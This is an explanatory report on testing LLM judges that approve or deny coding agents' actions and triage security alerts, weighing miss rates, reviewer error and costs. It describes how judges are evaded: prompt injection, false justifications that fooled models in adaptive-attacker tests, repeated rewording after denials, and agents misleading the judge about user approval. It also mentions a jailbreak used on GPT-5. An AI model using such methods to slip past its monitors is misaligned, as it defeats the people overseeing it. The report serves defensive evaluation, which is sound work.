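The judge did worse on the real cases, by a margin that chance probably doesn't explain. Anthropic's explanation of the misses gives some reason to suspect that synthetic cases are generally easier, although the comparison alone doesn't show this because the two sets contained different kinds of harm. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history,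 which the request could seem to permit. A synthetic case that contains only a suspicious upload doesn't test whether the judge can distinguish such a request from actual permission.

Anthropic took the 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so even these are not a random sample of harmful actions. Harmful actions that nobody noticed couldn't get into the test, which is verification bias again. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the judge missed about 4% of the dangerous commands that testers blocked and 12% of those they allowed. If the unnoticed actions at Anthropic were also harder for the judge, its true miss rate was higher than 17%.

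Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and compare different inputs for the judge. Giving the judge only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A design chosen using a test set tends to perform better on that set than on new cases, and with so few cases the difference could be quite large.

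A company can make its own seeded cases more realistic by starting from real requests and changing one detail, such as the destination of an upload. It should keep the earlier conversation, including anything that might look like permission. Reviewers can then try to pick out the seeded cases from a set that also contains real ones. If this is easy, the judge may be reacting to signs that a real attack wouldn't have. The company should hide some of the cases from whoever writes the policy and save them for a final test.

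To estimate how many attacks will get through, a company needs the miss rate from seeded cases and the number of attempts, which has to come from an audit of real traffic. At a miss rate of 17%, a company whose agents attempt 10 harmful actions a month would let through about two, and a company whose agents attempt 1,000 would let through 170.

### Security alerts with known answers

Researchers can test alert triage by replaying recorded network traffic in which they know which activity was an attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, SIABench, which includes 135 alerts, of which 55 are real attacks and 80 are false alarms. The researchers generated the alerts by running two public collections of traffic through standard detection tools, and labelled each alert by matching its addresses, ports and time to traffic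 already marked in the collections as malicious or harmless. The models received each alert with the recorded traffic and had to decide whether the alert was real.

| Model | Attacks identified, first collection | False alarms identified, first collection | Attacks identified, second collection | False alarms identified, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
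| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

The second collection shows that five attacks are too few to estimate how often a model misses them. All four models found four of the five, although the weakest misjudged more than half of the false alarms and the strongest misjudged none. The 95% interval for a detection rate of four out of five is roughly 38% to 96%, so the models' true miss rates could differ greatly.

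GPT-5's perfect score on 80 false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks, because by the $3/n$ rule its false-block rate could still be nearly 4%. The traffic collections were public before these models came out, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Jajodia and colleagues also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, because GPT-5 otherwise triggered policy errors on some of the benchmark's tasks. A company running a shadow trial would see those errors as missing verdicts.

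SIABench's triage test gives the models the relevant recording along with the alert, whereas an analyst usually has to search for the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested this harder task by replaying four days of recorded logs that included a multi-stage attack. Each agent started with one alert and could search the surrounding logs before escalating or dismissing it. The test had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and the agents never saw the labels.

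The study compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The best was also the simplest, making at most three searches before deciding. Although it missed 91 of the 225 attacks, it classified nearly 93% of all alerts correctly because it raised almost no false alarms. Its agreement rate with competent analysts would probably have been in the low nineties too.

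Empty searches help explain the misses. One approach, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The agent treated an empty result as evidence of a false alarm, although it may only have searched for the wrong thing. This does little harm when the alert really is a false alarm, since the agents nearly always dismissed those anyway, so the problem would be hard to notice in a real log where only one alert in 10,000 is an attack.

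Asking the agents to check their own work made their decisions less accurate. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. Another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. Agreement between the five approaches wasn't a reliable sign of correctness, since all five dismissed the same 26 attack alerts.

The researchers then built their own system, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides, using the strict rules for closing alerts described earlier. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

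That improvement is large, but the attack alerts in this test were unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and the test contained no harmless alerts from those rules. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts, two more than the researchers' system, with no false alarms. Such a filter would be unreliable in a real centre, where ordinary web errors are common. The 3.1% miss rate is little guide to how well the system detects attacks that look like normal activity, and the system missed all three alerts from one of the rarer stages. In a second recording, it missed one of 20 attack alerts, which gives an interval of about 1% to 24% for the miss rate.

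Because the correct answers are known, these tests can reveal attacks that an analyst and a judge might both have dismissed. But neither test had analysts rule on the same alerts, so the results don't show whether the models miss more attacks than people do. Both tests also begin with an alert. An attack that sets off no detection rule never reaches the judge, so a trial of alert triage can't count it as a miss.

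### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The estimates from the audit of 10,000 requests depend on the reviewers always being right. If they miss some harmful requests, a clean sample is weaker evidence. Suppose a test with seeded cases shows that reviewers recognise 80% of harmful requests. The upper limit on harmful joint approvals then rises from about 96 to about 120 (96 / 0.8), and the lowest plausible value for the judge's recall falls from 64% to about 60%.

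Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and call harmless requests harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, handles both kinds of error. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful requests, $q_1$ the share of harmful requests that reviewers recognise, and $q_0$ the share of harmless requests that they correctly clear. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share that the reviewers will call harmful is

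$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the harmful requests they catch, and the second is their false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the reviewers call 6 of the 300 joint approvals harmful, so $p$ is 2%. Tests show that they recognise 80% of harmful requests and clear 99% of harmless ones. The corrected share is

$$\theta = \frac{0.02 + 0.99 - 1}{0.99 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.79} \approx 1.3\%$$

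The corrected estimate for the 9,600 joint approvals is about 120 harmful requests, compared with 192 before correction. About half of the reviewers' six findings were probably false alarms.

When attacks are rare, this estimate is very sensitive to $q_0$. If reviewers actually clear 98% of harmless requests, the corrected share is zero, because false alarms alone would explain all six findings. If they clear 99% but find nothing harmful in the sample, the formula gives a negative number, which the team has to treat as zero.

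*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade answers, using human labels as the truth. It also gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$ as well as in the main sample. If the team had tested its reviewers on 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases, the interval for the 1.3% estimate would run from 0 to about 4.5%. So there might be no harmful requests among the joint approvals, or more than 400.

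The two groups of test cases contribute unequally to this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot first, perhaps ten cases of each kind, and using the results to decide how many more of each to label. In a security log, where almost every request is harmless, most of the labeling effort should go into harmless cases, because a small error in $q_0$ affects thousands of requests.

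The correction also assumes that the reviewers are about as accurate in the audit as they were in the test. Testing them on blatant attacks would break this assumption, because they would miss more of the subtle attacks in the real log. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such a mismatch can produce a badly wrong estimate, especially when $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is small. The formula divides by this number, which is 0.79 in the example, so an error in the numerator grows by about a quarter. If the number were 0.2, the error would grow fivefold.

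It is usually better to have a second and, if necessary, a third person check every request that the first reviewer calls harmful. The example has only six, so the checks take an hour or two, and they remove most of the false alarms. The team then needs to correct only for the harmful requests that the first reviewer missed, by dividing the confirmed share by $q_1$. If four of the six are confirmed, the estimate is $(4/300)/0.80$, or about 1.7%, which is about 160 requests in the whole log.

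## Testing whether adversarial inputs can sway the judge

Suppose the agent's upload request includes a false note saying the company has already cleared the report for publication. If the judge treats the note as true, it will approve a leak it would otherwise have denied.

Much of a judge's evidence comes from people or programs with an interest in the verdict. An intruder chooses the file names and commands that appear in an alert, an employee writes the reason on an access request, and a coding agent writes both the command under review and the explanation for it. The agent can mislead the judge without hostile intent. For example, Anthropic worries that its agent might tell the judge the user had implicitly approved an action earlier.

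In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text that the judge may treat as an instruction. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents on supercomputers, explains that language models don't inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile content in the data they read. The judge may also treat the text as evidence and believe a false justification. This is harder to prevent because explanations are often relevant and sometimes true.

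### Why shadow results understate the risk

The judge's verdicts have no effect during a shadow trial, so nobody gains by deceiving the judge. An intruder who wants an alert closed has to fool the analyst, and an employee who wants access has to persuade a manager. Hostile text written to mislead the agent or another tool may still reach the judge, but nobody has adapted it to this judge. A log with few successful manipulations is therefore weak evidence that the judge would resist them once its verdicts counted.

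The log also contains no retries after a denial, because nobody sees the judge's verdicts. Once the verdicts are enforced, a denied agent can reword its request, and employees will learn which reasons get approved. *ScopeJudge* warns that a judge without access to earlier actions is especially vulnerable to retries, because a misbehaving agent can try variations of a rejected action until the judge accepts one.

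A manipulated shadow verdict can still do harm later if the company uses it to train a model or as an example in the policy. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes an experiment in which tampering with 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score the judge gave the attacker's work. Attackers who could plant content online but not set its labels raised their scores by only 20%. An attacker who fools the judge in a shadow trial in effect sets the label as well as the content.

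Policies drafted from past behaviour have a similar problem. CrabTrap, Brex's proxy, can draft a policy from recorded traffic. If hostile text was steering an agent during the recording, the draft may permit the resulting requests, and the people who review it may not notice. In another study that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, small changes to a judge's written criteria lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by up to 27.9%, while it still did well on the usual benchmark. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria higher than the originals.

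The team should therefore use a logged case for training or policy writing only after someone has given it a reference verdict. It should also control who can edit the policy and rerun the seeded cases after every edit.

### A paired test

To test how easily the judge can be misled, the team takes seeded cases that the judge should deny and adds manipulative content to a copy of each. It then replays both versions and counts how many verdicts change from deny to approve.

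The added content must go where a real attacker could write, such as the reason field on an access form, and it must not change the correct verdict. If the team adds a message in which the user actually authorises the upload, approving it may be correct. When a test adds a false claim of clearance, the rest of the stored case must contradict it.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' plans for biological hazards, counts a flip when the decision is "allow" under attack and was "refuse" without it. By this definition, a case that the judge already approved can't flip. Here is an invented result for 200 harmful cases:

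| | Denied with the content | Approved with the content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denied without it** | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| **Approved without it** | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| **Total** | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The flip rate is 34 out of 170, or 20%. The judge's miss rate rises from 15% to 27.5%. That increase is smaller than the flip rate suggests, partly because in nine cases the adversarial content led the judge to deny something it would have approved. The team should report both figures, because the miss rate shows how much harm would get through if every attacker used this content, while the flip rate is closer to what an attacker could gain by using it only where it helps.

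As with misleading labels, only changes beyond the repeat rate count as an effect of the manipulation. If 5 of the 170 denials become approvals when the team reruns the unmanipulated version, the added text probably caused only about 29 of the 34 flips. A third version with neutral text of the same length would show whether the judge is responding to what the text claims or just to a longer input.

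The team should also report the flip rate by number of attempts, because a judge that doesn't flip on the first attempt may flip on the fifth. If the company plans to stop an agent after three denials in a row, as Anthropic does with unattended agents, the flip rate after three attempts matters most.

The hidden final set should include kinds of false claims that don't appear in the practice cases, as well as new phrasings of those that do. Otherwise, the judge's developers may only fix how it responds to particular wordings and leave the underlying weakness in place.

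Finally, the team needs a matched test on harmless cases. A judge can become much harder to fool by rejecting every explanation, but it will then deny uploads that the company has cleared. Half of the test cases should contain true explanations that resemble the false ones, and half should contain harmless work that involves hostile text, such as a developer editing a training document about prompt injection. Suppose a new prompt cuts the flips from 34 to 10 but raises false blocks in the harmless set from 1% to 15%. The company may have gained little, because many of those denials will go to a person who is tired of approving requests.

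### Canale's simulation of alert triage

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind for security alerts. It is a single-author study, and the architecture it tests comes from an essay by the same author. The test used a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 employees, 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. Conventional detection software first combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and services involved. It was instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert was closed.

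The main triage experiment included 73 attacks over a day and a half, and the detection software caught 39. An attack could produce several alerts, so Canale counted it as lost only if the model closed all of them. Two Gemini models each cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around 3. The smaller one, flash-lite, also lost 17 of the 39 attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 lost 12 (31%). With so few attacks, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 29% to 59% for flash-lite and 19% to 46% for Gemini 4.

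Manipulation probably caused few of those losses. The simulated logs contained some planted instructions, but a separate paired test found that fixed instructions of this sort rarely worked. Even when they filled every field that the attacker could write, flash-lite switched from keeping to closing only one attack, and it switched the other way on three. Gemini 4 never switched from keeping an attack to closing it. About 10% of verdicts changed between versions anyway, so one switch is no evidence of an effect.

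Canale then tested an adaptive attacker. A language model wrote text for the fields the attacker controlled, saw only the verdict, and tried again. This test used 46 attacks for flash-lite but only 28 for Gemini 4 because of a spending limit.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without manipulation | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Attacks left to target | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
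| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| Closed when a fixed policy limited the model | 30% (eight attempts) | 8% (four attempts) |

Flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks, including those it closed without any help. Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28 by the same count. The successful texts were plausible but false explanations of the activity and contained no instructions to the model. Telling a model to treat a field as data does not help it judge whether the data are true. More than 80% of attempts backfired, leading the model to call the activity malicious. Repeated attempts could therefore expose an attacker if the security team looks for them.

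The fixed policy in the last row let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. In the main triage experiment, this policy reduced flash-lite's lost attacks from 17 to 11 but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

Canale also tested a complete system, with better detection software in front of the model. The most severe alerts and those with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, and the confidence rule applied to the rest. Over three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached an analyst regardless of the model's output, so the model could keep only 25 from reaching one. Gemini 4 let all 25 through to analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The adaptive attacker targeted seven attacks but did not keep any of them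 from reaching an analyst.

The true loss rates could still be quite high, up to about 11% given no losses in 25 and up to about 35% given none in seven. When Canale ran the system on three new simulated periods, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

The policy on when the model could close an alert accounts for only part of the improvement, because the better detection software also helped. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the better software raised alerts on every account and machine that an attack touched. In the first of the three periods, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 ran behind the simpler detection software, compared with 67% when it ran behind the better one. Across all three periods, the policy let four more attacks reach analysts and added 2.5 false alarms a day.

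The confidence rule can also fail completely. Canale replaced Gemini 4 with small models trained on past alerts. These models gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, so they always met the threshold, and one of them failed on 15 of the 25 attacks. A limit on the judge should depend on something the judge doesn't produce, such as the risk score.

The simulated company faced far more attacks than a real one would, about 49 a day for 200 people, and the attacker was a small model with a limited budget, so the percentages are a poor forecast for any real security team. The finding that false explanations work better than instructions is more likely to hold elsewhere. Canale cites an earlier study in which Pandey and Bhujang found much the same.

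### Outside tests of Claude Code's judge

For coding agents, the most prominent result comes from a test Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run. The testers wrote hostile text into 72 scenarios to try to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data, and ran each scenario ten times. They withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with Claude Code's judge, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex judge.

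An agent that resists a particular trick once will probably resist it again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than ten independent tests. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises that upper limit to about 4%.

Even that limit applies to the whole product and is weak evidence about the judge. The average success rate against the Claude models was already 0.09% without a judge, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 19.03% without a judge to 5.83% with one. This is better evidence that a judge helps, although the two Codex settings may also differ in what the sandbox permits.

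The testers had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The attacks were therefore new to every model compared, but nobody had adapted them to those models. They were also designed to mislead the agent, and Claude Code's judge doesn't receive the web pages and files that contained them. The test therefore doesn't show how false claims in the material the judge does receive would affect it. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of its judge shortly before the results came out, which could change the comparison.

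In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the judge more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the judge had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then retested the judge with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

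Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this combines unseen attacks with those it used to improve the judge. If the old judge had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported changes would bring that down to about 8%. The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were or whether the new version blocked more harmless actions. It also cautions that these attacks were built to find the judge's weaknesses, and that 7% is not its miss rate on real traffic.

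### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to withhold from the judge any text that an attacker may have written, as Anthropic does with the agent's prose and tool outputs. The lost context may matter little, since the judge did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when Anthropic included this material, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it.

*ScopeJudge* tested how context affected eight judge models' decisions on 4,897 actions by agents doing security testing. Five professional testers had labelled every action, and 7.7% went beyond what the user had permitted. The median judge caught 0.5% of these violations when given only the general policy and the proposed action. When the judges also saw the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%, depending on the model. Further context helped much less. The most accurate judge, GLM-5.2, caught 87% when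 it also saw the agent's earlier actions and 86% when it saw the full transcript, which cost nearly twice as much. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% with the request alone and 84% with the full transcript, although a larger share of its denials were correct with the transcript.

A judge needs the request but can often do without the tool outputs. *ScopeJudge* did not test deliberate manipulation. If manipulation had any effect, it would make giving the judge the full transcript look worse.

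Withholding works only if the remaining text comes from someone the company trusts. In an access request, the requester writes the most important evidence, and a security alert consists largely of things an intruder did or typed. In these cases, the judge can check claims against systems that the requester can't edit. The judge should give no weight to a ticket number in a justification until a program has looked up the ticket and confirmed that it covers the action.

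Untrusted text can also end up in a trusted position. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge when the first agent hands out the task, while the judge can still compare the task with what the user wanted, and again when the results come back.

A second defence is to pass the input as escaped structured data. CrabTrap puts each web request into a JSON object, a standard format with named fields, and escapes special characters such as quotation marks. This stops text inside a field from ending the field early and being read as part of the policy. Franceschi writes that this "prevents prompt injection" through the request's address, headers or body.

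That claim is too strong. Escaping protects the format, which is enough for an ordinary program that never acts on a field's contents, but a language model still reads those contents, and a false explanation is just as persuasive with its quotation marks escaped. The models in Canale's simulation also received their evidence as a JSON object, with an explicit warning not to trust the fields, and false explanations still led them to close attacks. *Attestation is All You Need* lists structured prompts among the partial defences. Escaping takes little effort and is worth doing, but Franceschi gives no test results to show that it does more than protect the format.

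CrabTrap also limits how much of each request the judge reads, to 4 KB of headers and 16 KB of body, so that junk can't crowd out the policy. There is some evidence that long inputs are a weakness. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a test of a commercial judge from Alibaba that withstood conventional attacks but not one that included a lot of irrelevant text, which helped raise average scores from about 1.5 to over 6. However, the harmful part of a request may lie beyond the limit. CrabTrap warns the judge when it has cut something off. A stricter design would escalate every shortened request, and the team could use its log to see how many harmless requests that would affect.

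Anthropic separately scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. This mainly protects the agent, since the judge doesn't receive the tool results. The warning doesn't block anything, so a false alarm does little harm, but the agent may ignore a correct warning.

Research on screening is discouraging. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, three detection methods missed 40% to 100% of attacks. In another, attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. A committee of seven different models reduced their success rate to between 10% and 19%, but it requires seven model calls for every decision. Screening is also poorly suited to catching false explanations, because they resemble the honest ones in thousands of harmless cases.

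The last defence is a fixed rule that the judge can't override. CrabTrap applies its deny rules before the judge runs, so no text in the request can persuade the judge to allow something a rule forbids. Claude Code has "hard denies", categories such as sending data outside the company, which Anthropic says the judge is designed never to approve. Hard denies appear to offer less protection because the judge still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category, so a false claim that a destination is internal might still get the action approved.

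Fixed rules cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and they block the occasional legitimate exception. They suit actions that are rarely legitimate and easy for ordinary code to recognise, such as deleting a live database. They can't replace the judge for questions that depend on what the user asked for, as the 0.5% result in *ScopeJudge* shows.

### How far the wider research applies

Most research on manipulating LLM judges concerns judges that grade text, so its success rates don't transfer directly to security decisions. Many of the models tested are also old. In one study surveyed by Al Masoud and colleagues, attacks succeeded 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and simple instructions worked better than one of the more elaborate methods. Canale found that such instructions hardly worked on newer models. Newer models may have become better at ignoring commands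 in their evidence without becoming as good at doubting false claims, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Hiding which model is the judge probably offers little protection. Al Masoud and colleagues report that attacks developed on a small open model succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a different model without sending the company any suspicious requests.

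The wording of the judge's prompt may matter as much as the model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack on 12 models and compared several widely used prompt templates. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, changing only the template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A company can't just copy the best template, because *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the effect of a prompting strategy varies with the judging model. That study did not involve attacks, but its finding is a good reason to repeat the paired test whenever the company changes the template or the model.

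## Deciding how much authority the judge should get

After a shadow trial, a company knows roughly how often the judge and its own staff make each kind of mistake, and how easily an attacker can fool the judge. The company can then drop the judge, keep it in shadow mode, show people its verdicts as advice, let it deny requests but not approve them, let it approve only low-risk actions, or let it decide a whole class of requests. The choice can differ by type of request. In the invented log, the judge matched 90% of people's denials of shell commands but only 27% of their denials of uploads, so giving it the same authority over both would be odd.

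### The options and the evidence each one needs

It makes sense to stop if the judge catches almost nothing that people miss and its errors come from bad reasoning that more evidence wouldn't fix. It makes sense to keep shadowing if the estimates are still too uncertain to act on. If reviewers often found that the policy didn't settle a dispute, the company should rewrite the policy first, because another month under the old one would produce the same disputes.

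A shadow trial can't justify showing people the judge's verdicts, even as advice, because nobody in the trial saw a verdict. The company should first test on stored cases whether people who see the advice miss fewer attacks than people who don't.

If a judge can only deny requests, people still decide all the requests it doesn't deny. Its misses do no new harm unless people review less carefully because they know the judge has already checked the request. The company therefore mainly needs a reliable false-block rate, which an audit provides with fairly little work, and an estimate of how much harm a false block does.

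If the judge can only approve, false blocks hardly matter, because those requests go to a person as they do now. The company needs to know the miss rate, measured with seeded cases and manipulation tests on exactly the types of action that the judge may approve. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers this arrangement. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, explains that a language model assesses requests to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address. Actions it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. A stricter design would list the low-risk actions in ordinary code instead of letting the model decide which are safe, so that a misclassification couldn't widen the judge's authority.

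Letting the judge decide a whole class requires all of this evidence, plus the miss rate of the people who decide now. It also requires some idea of what happens after a denial, which a shadow log can't provide.

### Comparing expected costs

The average cost of a decision is

$$\pi\, m\, C_m + (1-\pi)\, f\, C_b + C_r$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $m$ is the miss rate, $C_m$ is the cost of a miss, $f$ is the false-block rate, $C_b$ is the cost of a false block, and $C_r$ is the cost of reviewing the request, including people's time and the model call.

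Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate for Claude Code's judge. If a judge has those error rates and one request in 10,000 is harmful, then for every 10,000 requests it stops 0.83 harmful ones on average and about 40 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its denials are correct.

The judge makes about 48 false blocks for each harmful request it stops. Leaving aside the price of the model calls, it is still worth having if a miss costs more than 48 times as much as a false block. If a false block costs $5, that threshold is about $240, and leaked customer data would cost far more. OpenAI, writing about a model that reviews code, argues that precision matters more for usability than recall, because defences often fail by being impractical. But a false block often only makes an agent retry, whereas a false alarm from a code reviewer takes up an engineer's time.

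The result depends heavily on the error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which Claude Code missed 81% of harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, the judge would wrongly block more than 10,000 requests for each harmful one it stopped. The test used 128 scenarios that varied in how vague the request was and how much damage the action could do. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the judge. The test results are a poor forecast for ordinary traffic, but a company whose staff often give agents vague instructions should measure its own rates.

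To compare the judge with people, suppose that a miss costs $10,000, a false block $5 and a model call one cent. A person spends 15 seconds on each prompt, which costs 25 cents. As in Anthropic's experiment, people miss 86% of harmful requests and catch 5% of those the judge misses. They also wrongly deny 1% of harmless requests, which is an invented figure. In the last arrangement below, people review only the judge's denials and spend $2 worth of time on each. They release 95% of the false blocks, but also 10% of the requests that the judge was right to stop.

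| Per 10,000 requests | Harmful let through | Harmless blocked | Cost of misses | Cost of false blocks | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 0.17 | 40 | $1,700 | $200 | $100 | $2,000 |
| **Human alone** | 0.86 | 100 | $8,600 | $500 | $2,500 | $11,600 |
| **Either may deny** | 0.16 | 140 | $1,600 | $700 | $2,600 | $4,900 |
| **Human reviews the judge's denials** | 0.25 | 2 | $2,500 | $10 | $180 | $2,700 |

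Approving everything without any check would cost $10,000, so on these assumptions asking people for approval costs more than it saves. Adding human review to the judge costs another $3,000 and prevents fewer than 0.01 harmful actions. The addition would be worthwhile only if the average missed harmful action cost more than about $340,000.

Having people review the judge's denials makes things slightly worse here. It saves $190 in false blocks but loses $830 through harmful requests that reviewers wrongly release. If a false block cost $50, perhaps because it ruined an overnight run, review would be cheaper, at about $2,800 compared with $3,800 for the judge alone. But reviewers who see 48 false alarms for each real danger will find it hard to stay careful. If they released as many dangerous commands as the testers approved, 88% of harmful requests would get through, slightly more than with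 no judge.

### Which actions still need a person

Security leaders disagree about requiring human approval. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that speakers at that conference called for human oversight of agents' high-risk actions. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa of Google Cloud telling another conference that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defence processes when the attacker is an AI agent. He added that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds.

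Both can be right, because the value of adding a human reviewer depends on the action being reviewed. Suppose that one in 100 requests to change a live database is harmful, and that a careful reviewer spends a minute on each request and catches half of the harmful ones the judge misses. Over 10,000 requests, the reviewer costs about $10,500, including the cost of false blocks, and stops 8.5 more harmful changes. The reviewer is therefore worth the money if each missed change would cost more than about $1,200, and an hour without the database could easily cost more than that. Most companies also get few such requests, so the reviewer is less likely to start approving them without reading them.

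Comparing average losses can also understate the case for having people decide. In an average, one loss of $10 million counts the same as a thousand losses of $10,000, but the company might not survive the single large one.

Although Anthropic has reason to promote its judge, it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also calls switching to the judge "arguably a regression" for someone who already reads every request carefully.

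For routine actions, Anthropic has some evidence from real use that its judge does better than manual approval prompts. It took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the judge. However, users chose the mode themselves, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in sessions with the judge, that alone would lower the judge's percentage. The difference is consistent with the experiment on the testers, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

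When speed matters, the judge can sometimes act first and a person can check afterwards. An analyst can reconnect a laptop a few minutes after the judge wrongly cuts it off the network, but checking afterwards doesn't help if the judge has wrongly wiped it.

### What happens after a denial

If the judge's denial in the upload example had been enforced, the agent might have asked someone to repair the internal drive, or it might have tried another public site. The log doesn't record what it would have done, because the upload went ahead and everything the agent did later in that session followed it.

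The team therefore can't predict interruptions by adding up the shadow denials. If a human approves an upload that the judge would have denied, and the agent then uploads twenty more files, the log may show twenty more denials, even though one real denial might have changed the agent's plan. Another agent might respond to a real denial by rewording the request five times. The same problem arises when the human denies something the judge would have approved, since nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Each session is a reliable forecast of live traffic only up to the first disagreement between the judge and the human.

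The best published figures on what agents do after a denial come from judges that already have authority. In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions, the judge reviewed 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Seven denials are too few for a reliable rate, but Trębacz and colleagues report that agents found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials across OpenAI's internal deployment. They don't explain how they decided that a solution was acceptable. If they only meant that the judge approved the next attempt, some of these solutions could have been workarounds that the judge failed to catch, which the team says it also monitors for.

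Cursor's figures of 4% of reviewed actions blocked and 7% of chats interrupted are harder to interpret. Gomes and McPeak say that in most blocked cases the agent can continue more safely, but they don't say how many reviewed actions a typical chat contains, so we can't calculate a recovery rate from the two percentages. Some business customers previously had about 40% of their actions blocked, they say. The drop to 4% is a big improvement if it holds for those same customers, but they don't report whether it does.

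A count of denials also doesn't show that a judge is useful. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of coding sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the judge is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had 26 harmless actions.

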